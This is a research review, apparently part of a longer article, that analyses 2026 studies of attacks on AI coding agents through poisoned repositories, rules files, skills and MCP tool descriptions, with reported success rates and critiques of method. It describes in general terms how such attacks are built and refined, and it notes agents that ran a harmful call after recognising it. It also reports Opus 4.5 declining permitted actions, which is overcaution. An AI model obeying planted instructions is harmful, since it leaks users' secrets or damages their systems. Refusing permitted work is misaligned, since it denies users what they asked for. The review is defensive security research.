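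In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a well-meant rules file of 278 words reduced Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because the agent followed a rule that clashed with the tasks. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the drop. Dhuri ran each task only once per condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a lower score after someone adds a file is not by itself evidence that the file was malicious.

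The ten trials in *Bad Memory* repeat one task with one planted text. They give some evidence of how consistently a model responds to that text, but they can't show whether other tasks or texts would give similar results.

### Poisoned repositories

Malicious code in ordinary project files takes effect as soon as someone runs it, whereas a malicious instruction file works only if the model follows it. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of code with an automated system that adds it to a working repository. The system tries the modified repository on a target agent and, if the agent notices the code, revises it and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

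The researchers, mainly at Baidu, started from 136 harmless repositories in nine programming languages. They assigned 34 to each of four agents: Codex with GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, OpenClaw with GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's own harness with V4-Flash. In each test, the agent received an ordinary development task. The malicious code had one of four aims. Automated checks determined whether the attack had succeeded, for example by testing whether a planted secret had reached the attacker's mailbox.

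| Attacker's aim | Successfully poisoned repositories |
|---|---|
| Stealing data | 74 of 132 (56%) |
| Destroying files | 72 of 132 (55%) |
| Tampering with security settings | 108 of 136 (79%) |
| Planting a backdoor | 130 of 136 (96%) |

The overall rate was 71.6%, ranging from 64.7% for Claude Code to 75.0% for DeepSeek's harness. These figures count a repository as a success if any attempt worked, and the system made about eight attempts per repository for the first two aims. Eight independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once 57% of the time. The rates therefore reasonably measure what a persistent attacker with a copy of the agent could achieve, but they overstate the risk from a single attempt.

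The researchers turned the 384 successful attacks into a benchmark and replayed them on other combinations of harness and model. Because the benchmark excludes failed attempts, its rates don't estimate how often poisoned repositories work in general. Some totals are also inflated because they include repositories that the system developed against the agent being tested, which count as successes by definition. For example, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 has a total rate of 45.3%, but 88 of the 384 repositories came from attacks on that combination. Its rate on the other 296 is about 29%.

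The comparisons between models leave out such cases to avoid this problem. Changing the model within a fixed harness moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the harness around a fixed model moved it by at most 9.1 points. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of the four main models in every harness, between 27.6% and 29.4%. Newer models were not always safer. GLM-5.3 had about half the rate of GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro did no better than V4-Flash.

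In tests of poisoned setup documents, Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found a much larger effect of the harness than *Trojan Horse* did. The same model caught an untrusted package source in all 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 with another. It caught a different untrusted source in none of 10 runs with the first harness and in all 10 with the second. Such opposite effects can cancel in an average over many attacks, so the small average effect in *Trojan Horse* doesn't mean that the harness is unimportant for a given attack.

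Yang, Hou and colleagues left the attack generator and the poisoned repositories out of their public release to prevent misuse, though they plan to offer controlled access to the benchmark. The precaution is sensible but makes the results harder for others to check.

### How the user's request changes the risk

The person using the agent also affects whether an attack works. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Payload* with their benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). They kept the attacker's goal fixed (stealing a planted secret) and varied what the user asked for, how the user phrased it, and what skills or rules the user had given the agent.

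The researchers combined four tasks, four styles of phrasing and three settings for skills and rules, for 48 combinations. They tested each combination on 20 real repositories with two versions of the attack, for 1,920 runs in total, all on Codex with GPT-5.4. A simulated server recorded whether the secret left the test environment. A separate language model read the transcripts to check whether the agent had warned the user.

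| Task | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

Each task had about 480 runs. The attack succeeded about 5.3 times as often when the user asked for the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix. This ratio is calculated from the paper's rates, although the paper reports a 4.5-fold difference. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the runs as independent when many use the same repository, but the gap is much too large for this to explain.

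The results for running tests and installing the project are harder to compare because the malicious code was in a test file for the first task and a build file for the second. The two repair tasks also used the test file, so they and the test-running task are easier to compare with one another.

Running tests is so risky because the attack often succeeds even after the agent has opened the poisoned file. In a further analysis, the agent opened the file less often in test runs (72.3%) than in installation runs (86.4%). Once it had opened the file, however, the attack succeeded more often in test runs (51.3% against 26.4%), and the agent warned the user less often (11.3% against 35.7%). Zhu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent preparing an installation inspects build files, whereas an agent running tests treats test files as code to run.

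These figures also imply that an attack can succeed without the agent reading the malicious code. In about 37% of the test runs (0.723 × 0.513), the agent opened the file and the attack succeeded, but the total success rate in this analysis was 44.7%. The difference of 7 or 8 percentage points must come from runs in which the agent executed the file without opening it. The installation runs give a similar figure.

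The phrasing of the request mattered much less. Very short, indirect requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% (95% interval 2% to 49%). The researchers give two incompatible explanations. They suggest in one place that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and find the malicious code, and in another that the agent does less and never reaches it. Their worked example supports the second explanation. The agent made 52 tool calls for the standard request but 37 for the short one, which prevented the attack only because the agent did less testing.

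Adding security rules made Codex warn the user more often but did not significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. A security-focused AGENTS.md did reduce attack success in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026), from 25.7% to 10.2%, with 1,000 sessions in each condition. That attack was a written instruction to run a script, which the rule specifically prohibited. In CIPR's test-running task, the user had asked the agent to run the files that contained the malicious code, so a general rule was harder to apply. Day and colleagues tested only one model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, so other models may respond differently.

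The CIPR experiments are also limited because the agents could act without approval and the only goal was data theft, not lasting compromise. When the researchers repeated part of the experiments with other agents and models, running tests was again the riskiest task, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination.

### Attacks that change the instruction file

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) examined an earlier step, whether a malicious bug report can make an agent damage its own working environment. In tests on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, 66.5% of the malicious requests got past all the defences of the agent and the model.

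*IssueTrojanBench: 79% Attack Success Rate* (2026), a summary on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog, describes an experiment with malicious issues. The researchers wrote six issues for two open-source projects, turned them into 696 variants, and ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model, for 4,176 runs. Issues that told the agent to weaken the rules in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md succeeded 84.7% of the time. The success rates for the other three attack categories were 96.6% for installing malicious packages, 59.8% for planting scripts that would run again later, and 24.9% for overloading the computer.

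Gadgil and colleagues had difficulty getting agents to alter their own files. Agents may have done so more readily in the tests that produced the 84.7% rate because the user had asked them to resolve the issue, so changing a file could look like part of the job. That rate also covers only the write stage.

The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. All 696 variants come from six original issues, and changes to language, capitalisation and position did not affect the outcome. If variants of the same issue nearly always succeed or fail together, thousands of runs provide little more information than a few dozen. The results are strong evidence about those six issues but much weaker evidence about malicious issues in general.

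According to the summary, the success rate was 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code. The researchers ran Claude Code with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the summary gives the same 41.1% for Sonnet 4.6, so the Claude Code figure probably covers only the Sonnet runs. If so, the gap between Codex and Claude Code is mostly a difference between models. This would fit Singh and colleagues' finding that almost all refusals came from the models and not from the harnesses, the software around them. In the summary's breakdown of about 1,400 blocked runs, the harnesses' own defences blocked none.

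## Experiments on skills

A skill guides the agent like documentation, but like a software dependency, it also stays installed and can run code with the agent's permissions. *SkillJect* (2026) therefore describes skills as closer to software plugins than to passive context.

This mixture weakens a common defence against prompt injection, which is to stop a model from obeying instructions in data, such as an email it has to summarise. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that a skill consists entirely of instructions, so the agent has to work out which of them are harmful. Whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the setting. For example, sending test results to an outside service is a leak unless the company uses that service, in which case it is routine.

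### Listing, selection, loading and execution

A skill can influence an agent at four points. The first is listing, when the harness shows the model the skill's short description, even in sessions that never use the skill. In one of Schmotz and colleagues' tests, the attacker controlled a sentence of the description as well as part of the main text. Across three models, this raised the average rate at which agents carried out the planted instruction from 38.7% to 52.8%. A reviewer who reads only the main text would miss the attacker's sentence in the description.

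To select a skill, the agent compares the skills' descriptions with its task. If the library is large, a search program may first return the closest matches. The agent then loads the chosen skill's full instructions and may also open its reference documents.

The last point is execution, when the agent runs the skill's scripts or code it has adapted from the skill's examples. A script can run without its text entering the context, and Schmotz and colleagues found that models often ran scripts without checking them.

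All the experiments below skip the step of getting the skill installed, and one also skips selection and loading, so their rates don't measure how often a skill on a public marketplace would succeed.

### Malicious skills in a single task

*Skill-Inject* (February 2026) pairs 23 skills with ordinary tasks and adds a malicious instruction to each skill. Some instructions are plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files. Others are ambiguous, and the researchers tested these with no policy, with a policy that forbade the action and with one that allowed it. The GPT models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code and the Gemini models in Gemini CLI, all with the skills already installed.

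A language model judged whether the attack succeeded and whether the user's task was completed, using the agent's output, its working folder and a log of its commands. The table shows eight of the models. The last column gives the share of user tasks completed in the tests with ambiguous instructions and no policy.

| Model | Ambiguous, no policy | Ambiguous, forbidden | Plainly harmful | User's task completed |
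|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 46.3% | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 15.9% | 96.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 42.7% | 89.6% |

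The attack rates cover 139 instruction-task pairs for the ambiguous instructions and 82 for the plainly harmful ones. They come from the paper's detailed results, which differ from its running text. For example, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash with no policy is 67.6% in the detailed results but 79.0% in the text.

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest attack rates but also completed the fewest tasks, so it may appear safe partly because it failed to follow skills at all. Opus 4.5 carried out the ambiguous action in only 1.4% of cases when the policy expressly allowed it, compared with 26.6% when there was no policy, so it would have been unhelpful to an organisation that wanted the action. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the model treated the permission itself as suspicious.

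These rates come from single runs, but many people may install a popular skill and use it for different tasks. The researchers also ran 36 plainly harmful instructions five times each under varied conditions. Depending on the model, between 16.7% and 83.3% of the instructions worked at least once.

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested a larger set called PoisonedSkills. Experts wrote 81 malicious skills, which a language model expanded into 1,070. The researchers ran all of them on eight combinations of harness and model, assuming that the agent had already found and loaded the skill.

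Their headline "bypass rate" runs from 11.6% to 33.5%, but it counts a run as a success if the agent merely wrote the malicious code. The agents executed the code in 2.3% to 27.1% of runs. Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 3.8% and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.2%. The other six combinations paired three models with two harnesses:

| Model | Executed on Claude Code | Executed on OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
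| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 25.5% |

The paper concludes that a harness's own protections matter a lot for a weakly trained model and hardly at all for a strongly trained one such as Sonnet 4.6. It bases this on a narrow count, the number of skills that the agent refused on Claude Code but executed on OpenHands, which was only five for Sonnet 4.6 and 219 for GLM-4.7. But Sonnet 4.6's total execution rate rose more than fourfold on OpenHands, so the harness seems to matter for both models.

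Technical errors make two of the rates hard to interpret. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 failed to complete 64.5% of its runs and Codex failed to complete 61.0%, and the study counts these runs as failed attacks. If they are excluded, the execution rates are 71.8% (273 of 380) for OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 and 9.8% (41 of 417) for Codex, but these figures are also uncertain because the completed runs may not be typical.

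Sonnet 4.6 also served as the judge, classifying each run by whether the agent refused, wrote code or executed code. Two experts checked a random 10% of its verdicts, and agreement was high. Qu and colleagues don't report how often the agents completed the user's own task, so their results can't show whether a victim would have noticed anything wrong.

The risk assessment by Yang and colleagues (August 2026) reported much higher figures because it counted what agents said they would do. The researchers made 2,826 malicious skill files from 471 known attack commands and placed each in a test repository. The user always asked for a small web app and told the agent to review the available skills first. The harness approved every action automatically.

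Gemini CLI stated an intention to run the malicious command, or appeared to run it, in 95.5% of completed runs, and Qwen Code did so in 71.6%. A rule that corrected one kind of judging error raised these figures to 96.1% and 74.0%. But a separate check confirmed execution in only one of 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to their two-minute time limit and restricted test environment. They may be right, but the study still measures willingness to run the command, so its 96.1% for Gemini CLI isn't comparable with the execution rates for PoisonedSkills.

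Three small language models judged the runs by majority vote. For Qwen Code, the rate would have been 22.4% with one judge alone, 72.3% with another and 94.8% with the third, and the three agreed no more often than expected by chance. Qwen Code often mentioned the command and moved on to the web app without saying whether it would run the command, and the judges classified these responses differently. One of the researchers labelled a sample of transcripts without seeing the votes, and those labels largely agreed with the majority.

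The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in 1.99% of runs. More often, an attack failed because the agent never mentioned the command, or mentioned it but did not act on it. Qwen Code also skipped the command 74 times because it seemed irrelevant to the web app. It might not have skipped a malicious step that looked relevant. The researchers did not score whether the web app worked.

### A skill that changes between tasks

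All three studies judge an attack within a single task. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added attacks that need two tasks. Its benchmark, released in June 2026, contains two kinds of malicious skill. A fixed skill carries its harmful content from the start and can do harm in any task that uses it. A self-mutating skill does no obvious harm in the first task but changes its own installed files while that task runs, then does harm when a later task uses it.

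For a fixed skill, the researchers ran one task with the skill installed and then checked the environment. For a self-mutating skill, they ran one task, copied the resulting skill folder into the environment for a second task, and checked for harm after that task. Only this folder carried over, so any harm had to come through the skill's files.

The benchmark has 687 tests of fixed skills, covering 57 tasks and 71 skills. The 192 tests of self-mutating skills are less varied, with 12 pairs of tasks, six skills and a single method of changing the files. A script checked each result, for example by looking for a particular change to a file. A language model judged from the transcript whether the agent had used the poisoned file and whether it had refused. Its verdicts closely matched a human's on a sample of 50.

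In the table, "if used" means the attack success rate among runs in which the agent read or executed the poisoned file.

| Harness and model | Fixed: success | Fixed: if used | Fixed: refused | Self-mutating: success | Self-mutating: if used | Self-mutating: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 25.3% | 51.6% | 70.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 9.4% | 41.5% | 14.1% |
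| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% | 69.3% | 77.4% | 1.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% | 45.8% | 61.4% | 0.5% |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 68.4% | 5.8% | 51.6% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 42.4% | 58.8% | 3.6% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 0.0% |

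Self-mutating skills succeeded less often with every agent, as expected for an attack that has to work twice, but the difference was under three percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen-3.6. The two sets also use different tasks and skills, which could also contribute to the gap.

Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.7 for both kinds of skill, but its 9.4% rate for self-mutating skills probably overstates its resistance. When it used the poisoned file, the attack succeeded about as often (41.5%) as with a fixed skill (41.3%). Dividing 9.4% by 41.5% suggests that it used the file in only about 23% of the tests. It may simply have done the other tasks its own way, without recognising any threat. If so, a later version that followed skills more closely might be easier to attack.

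Seven of the eight agents refused self-mutating skills less often than fixed ones. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate fell from 25.3% to 2.1%, and Kimi K2.6's from 20.0% to zero. Ning and colleagues attribute this to the delay, since an agent that sees no harmful outcome in the first task has less reason to be suspicious. Part of the drop may instead be due to file type, because every self-mutating skill relied on a script to make the change, while most of the fixed skills' poisoned files were documents. Agents often ran scripts without reading them, which gave them no chance to notice the attack and refuse. It would be fairer to compare fixed and self-mutating skills that both used scripts.

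Self-mutating skills also undermine two ordinary precautions. A team might try a new skill on a harmless task and approve it if nothing goes wrong, but the trial itself could change the skill. Approval at installation also doesn't cover later changes, whether the skill is altered during use or by a malicious update. The attack requires that the agent can write to the skill folder and that the changes last until the next session. A harness that made installed skills read-only, or restored a clean copy before each session, should prevent this particular attack.

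Agents usually completed the user's task about as often with a malicious skill as with a clean one. Sonnet 4.6 completed 45.0% of tasks with clean skills and 45.1% with malicious ones. Across six agents, the user's task succeeded in 48.1% of the runs in which a fixed skill's attack worked, close to those agents' average of about 49% with clean skills. A user therefore couldn't rule out an attack just because the task had succeeded. Opus 4.7 was the exception, as its task success fell from 61.4% to 47.6%. It refused most often, and an agent that rejects a suspicious skill may also lose the instructions it needs for the task.

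These rates are for skills that had passed several filters. Ning and colleagues chose files that agents normally open, and discarded about 30% of candidate attacks after trying them on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. They discarded candidates for being badly constructed, not for failing, but this may still have favoured attacks that suit those two agents.

### Agents that copy malicious skills into new ones

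Some agents write skills as well as use them. After solving a problem, they save the solution as a tool in a library, where it can be found and reused in later tasks. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent bases a new tool on a malicious skill. If the agent copies the harmful code, it has written a second malicious skill and saved it to the library under a new name.

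In one experiment, a skill library contained eight malicious skills and 232 harmless ones. For each of 153 software problems, the agent saw the source code of the five skills that best matched the task and had to write a reusable tool. It could read the existing skills but not run them directly, so it could cause harm only by copying their code. An automated check looked for the planted pattern in the new tool, and a local test server recorded whether the harmful code ran.

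The six models added a new malicious skill to the library in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. For every model, at least one planted skill was among the five matches in 78.4% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the pattern in 53.3% of those tasks, or 41.8% of all tasks, while GPT-OSS-120B copied it in 25.9% of them, or 20.3% of all tasks. The code also nearly always ran.

A real attacker would first have to get skills into the library. The set-up also favoured the attack because the researchers chose tasks that were likely to call for a tool and told the agent to write one each time. Across all 500 benchmark tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8%. The paper's highest figure, 86.7%, is for planted skills aimed at one kind of task and represents 13 of only 15 tasks. The control for those tasks scored 46.7%. It is unclear how much of the 86.7% the attack caused, because the paper sometimes describes its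 controls as free of harmful code and sometimes as lacking only the features that encouraged copying.

Wu and colleagues then ran five rounds, each time replacing half of the library's non-planted skills with ones the agent had just written. In one version of the experiment, the eight planted skills stayed in place. In the other, the researchers removed them after the first round, as a marketplace might after a complaint.

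The rate for the model Qwen3-Coder-Next rose from 34.6% to 66.7% while the planted skills were in place. It still reached 68% after the skills were removed, because the agent kept copying its own copies. The infection also persisted in Gemma 4 and Devstral. It disappeared immediately in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, and declined slowly in GPT-OSS-120B.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied most readily at the start, so a willingness to copy can't explain these differences alone. Wu and colleagues use a formula from the study of epidemics:

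ρ = c × q × φ

Here ρ is the average number of new malicious skills each existing one produces per round, c is the chance that the agent copies a malicious skill it has been shown, q is the number of times per round the search returns that skill, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. In an invented example where c and φ are both 0.5, a skill that the search returns three times per round produces 0.75 copies on average, so the infection shrinks. If the search returns it six times, it produces 1.5 copies and the infection can grow.

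DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote narrow tools that rarely matched later tasks, so their q was low, whereas Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general ones that kept reappearing. The formula isn't a reliable predictor, though, because with the researchers' own estimates it wrongly predicted that the infection would persist in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fast turnover of the library also helped the infection spread. When the researchers left the planted skills in place but replaced only a quarter of the library per round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate did not grow.

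The formula also suggests two ways to stop the spread. An instruction not to copy the suspicious pattern reduced c, and the rate in the main tests fell to 1.8% or less. Keeping new skills out of the searchable library until a trusted person approves them would reduce q almost to zero, but it would also slow the learning the library is for.

The instruction seems to have had little effect on the useful task, but the study's measure of this is weak. It counts a task as complete if the agent submits any answer, correct or not, within its step limit.

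Wu and colleagues found similar rates when they repeated the main attack on Claude Code and OpenHands. The study covers only executable tools that the agent writes itself and excludes skills that consist of written instructions, so it doesn't show that Claude Code's ordinary skills spread in this way.

### Skills made from past work

An agent can also build a skill from records of its earlier work by dropping the details and saving the steps as a general procedure. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful step can survive this process while the signs that would reveal it are lost.

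The team, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, assumed that an attacker had already placed poisoned records among those the agent learns from. They gave 65 such records to SkillX and Anything2Skill, two systems that turn past work into skills. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash converted the records and judged whether records and skills were malicious.

The judge flagged 98.5% of the 65 original records but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because SkillX made about four skills from each record. If only one of those four contained the harmful step, a perfect judge would flag just 25% of the skills.

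The comparison is fairer for Anything2Skill, which typically made one skill per record, though it produced skills from only 27 of the 65 records. Here the share that the judge flagged fell from 100% to 44.4%. The loss of warning signs therefore looks real, but it may be smaller than the headline figure.

Deleting the poisoned records didn't delete the skills, because the skills are in a separate store. This is one reason why cleaning up after an attack is difficult. In a test of 25 tasks, SkillX chose a harmful skill in ten tasks before the deletion and eight after it. The paper reports this as 80% persistence, but the figure is very uncertain because it is based on only ten cases.

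In a larger test, SkillX chose a harmful skill for 18 of 32 tasks that matched the attacks (56.2%), and for 3 of 15 unrelated tasks. But 305 of the 356 skills in the library came from poisoned records, far more than an attacker could normally expect.

Ying and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent chose a skill that DeepSeek-V4-Flash or a pattern search recognised as harmful. A skill that escaped both detectors didn't count, so the study can't show how often a harmful skill was both hidden and effective. The study also didn't measure whether the user's task succeeded. In a small additional check, the model wrote dangerous code in three of four poisoned tasks, but the researchers didn't run the code against live services.

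A skill can also become unsafe because it leaves out the conditions under which a procedure was appropriate. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes this risk in agents that repeatedly turn successful work into general rules. For example, skipping a backup may be sensible in a throwaway test environment, but the agent may later apply the same rule to a customer's database, where it is unsafe.

Skills can make agents less safe even without an attacker. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents that received records of harmless past work with agents that received skills made from the same records. The skills raised the rate of unsafe actions on all three benchmarks, by 16.0, 5.9 and 6.2 percentage points. The comparison used only one model, Qwen3-30B, so the size of the effect may differ for other models.

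## Experiments on tool descriptions and MCP connections

A malicious skill consists of files on the user's computer, where someone can inspect them. With MCP, the text comes from a server that somebody else may run, and the harness can fetch it again in every new session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of source code, found MCP support in eight of eleven agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

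### What the model receives from a server

Each tool on an MCP server has a name, a description and parameters (such as a file name or an email address), which can have their own descriptions. The model uses the tool descriptions to choose an action and the parameter descriptions to fill in the call. The server then returns a result, which the model uses to decide what to do next. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) traced the descriptions through the code of eleven frameworks for building agents and found that every framework passed them to the model without checking their content.

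A tool's description can affect the agent's work even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model reads the descriptions before choosing which tool to use. Suppose a team connects a server for looking up public holidays, and the tool's description includes an instruction to write all dates in the project with the day first. When a developer asks for a new changelog entry, the agent may write the date that way without calling the holiday tool. A hostile description can similarly lead the agent to misuse another tool that the user already trusts, in which case a log of calls to the attacker's server could be empty.

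Hostile text that works in a tool's results, which the model sees only after calling the tool, may not work in the tool's description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved hostile text from an older benchmark of poisoned results into tool descriptions. This text succeeded in 0.1% of cases on Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, compared with 41.8% for their own poisoned descriptions.

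A saved connection makes the influence last because the harness contacts the server again in the next session and receives the same description. The agent doesn't have to write anything to memory, and deleting the old conversation or clearing the agent's notes doesn't stop this. The description usually isn't in the project, so a code reviewer won't see it.

Harnesses differ in how much of the tool description text they load into the model's context. Claude Code by default fetches full definitions only when needed, so a poisoned description may stay out of context until the model searches for a tool of that kind. Wang and colleagues put every description in the prompt, so their results apply most directly to harnesses that do the same, such as Codex.

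### Three failures of trust

In the simplest case, the user trusts a publisher whose server is malicious from the start. The hostile text may be there on the first day, so a careful inspection could reveal it.

Inspecting a server before approval can't catch changes made afterwards, which *ETDI* (2025) calls a "rug pull". Approval is typically tied to the tool's name, so it remains in place when the tool's content changes. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a new tool list with the previous one.

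Asking users to approve each call is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because they may not see the tool description that led to the call. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source programs and development kits had no approval step for MCP calls by default.

Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry in *Same Name, Different Server*. About half (51.1%) had changed what they advertised, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Much of this could be ordinary maintenance, so a change is not suspicious in itself. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the comparison can't show how often the text that reaches the model changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how often live tools need to be rescanned.

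In the third case, a project's settings add the server. The user trusts a repository, and the harness extends that trust to a server somebody else chose. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) lists settings that connect to an attacker's server as soon as a developer opens the project, though some harnesses first ask whether the user trusts it. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a malicious server already running may also add itself to the harness's saved settings and so survive a restart.

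It is unclear who should prevent these failures. Four organisations that maintain MCP software rejected all five reports that Shaikh and Montaruli sent them. One replied that the program using the tools should review each call, and another that users should vet servers as they would any outside service.

### Tests on general tool-using agents

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the agent a harmless request. They recorded the model's tool calls without executing them, and counted the attack as successful if a call to a legitimate tool would have carried out the attacker's aim. They report 1,348 test cases, although their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

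The researchers tested 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 20 settings. Attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid outputs on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. These rates omit some cases in which the description influenced the agent, because the researchers counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures. Outright refusals were rare, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

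The paper concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the average rate for the four Qwen3 models from 15.0% to 44.5%, which supports this conclusion. The evidence on size is weaker, because the 14-billion-parameter model had a lower rate than the 8-billion one with reasoning on or off, and the largest model had a lower rate than the second largest.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a newer test in July 2026, with 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups (the eleven frameworks and one set-up without a framework). The test used general agents, not coding agents. The table shows some of the results, each based on 354 to 534 scored runs.

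| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Overall, the attacks succeeded in 22.9% of 9,215 scored runs. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the researchers let the agents' tool calls run. Their test server, standing in for the attacker's, received a request in 742 runs (8.1%) and the planted secret in 255 (2.8%). Most of the other successes were calls to tools on the malicious server, which the researchers had built to return a dummy reply. A real attacker's server could have received data from those calls too, so the 2.8% probably understates the possible harm.

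The drop in the average from 36.5% to 22.9% is weak evidence of progress, because the tests are so different. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. They didn't measure how well the agents completed tasks without an attack, so DeepSeek-R1's low rate may just reflect poor tool use in their set-up.

Comparisons within the newer test are more informative. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all had attack success rates below 2%, while two older ones, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's newer large model, by contrast, had twice the rate of its predecessor. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, far more often than any model in MCPTox. The scenarios came from published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar attacks, and those models might do worse against new ones. In four of Sonnet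 5's ten failures, the model identified the injection but still made the harmful call.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested agents that use tools offered by web pages, also found mixed progress. In one condition that relied on the tool's description, the attack success rate fell from 72% for GPT-4o to 35% for GPT-5.4. In another, it rose from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50% for Claude Opus 4.6.

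In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, individual models' rates could differ greatly between frameworks even when the average across models was similar. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, but Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine.

### Tests on coding agents

Much less evidence concerns coding agents in particular. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu and colleagues) compares eleven security evaluations of coding agents, including its own, and only three cover tool interfaces. One of the three, *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether one tool description could make a coding agent run an attacker's command regardless of what the user asked for. An automated system revised each description after trying it on two, four or eight sample requests.

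The researchers first tested simulated versions of Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae, built from the products' leaked internal prompts and running on Claude 4 Sonnet. Each agent faced 100 tests, with ten user requests for each of ten commands. The average success rate was 70%, 82% or 87%, depending on the number of sample requests.

On the real products, the average fell to about 50%, with 72% for Trae, 63% for Cursor and 41% for Copilot. The success rate of an earlier, handwritten attack fell from 50% in simulation to 2% on the real products. The simulations seem to lack some of the products' protections, so their rates shouldn't be used as estimates for the real products.

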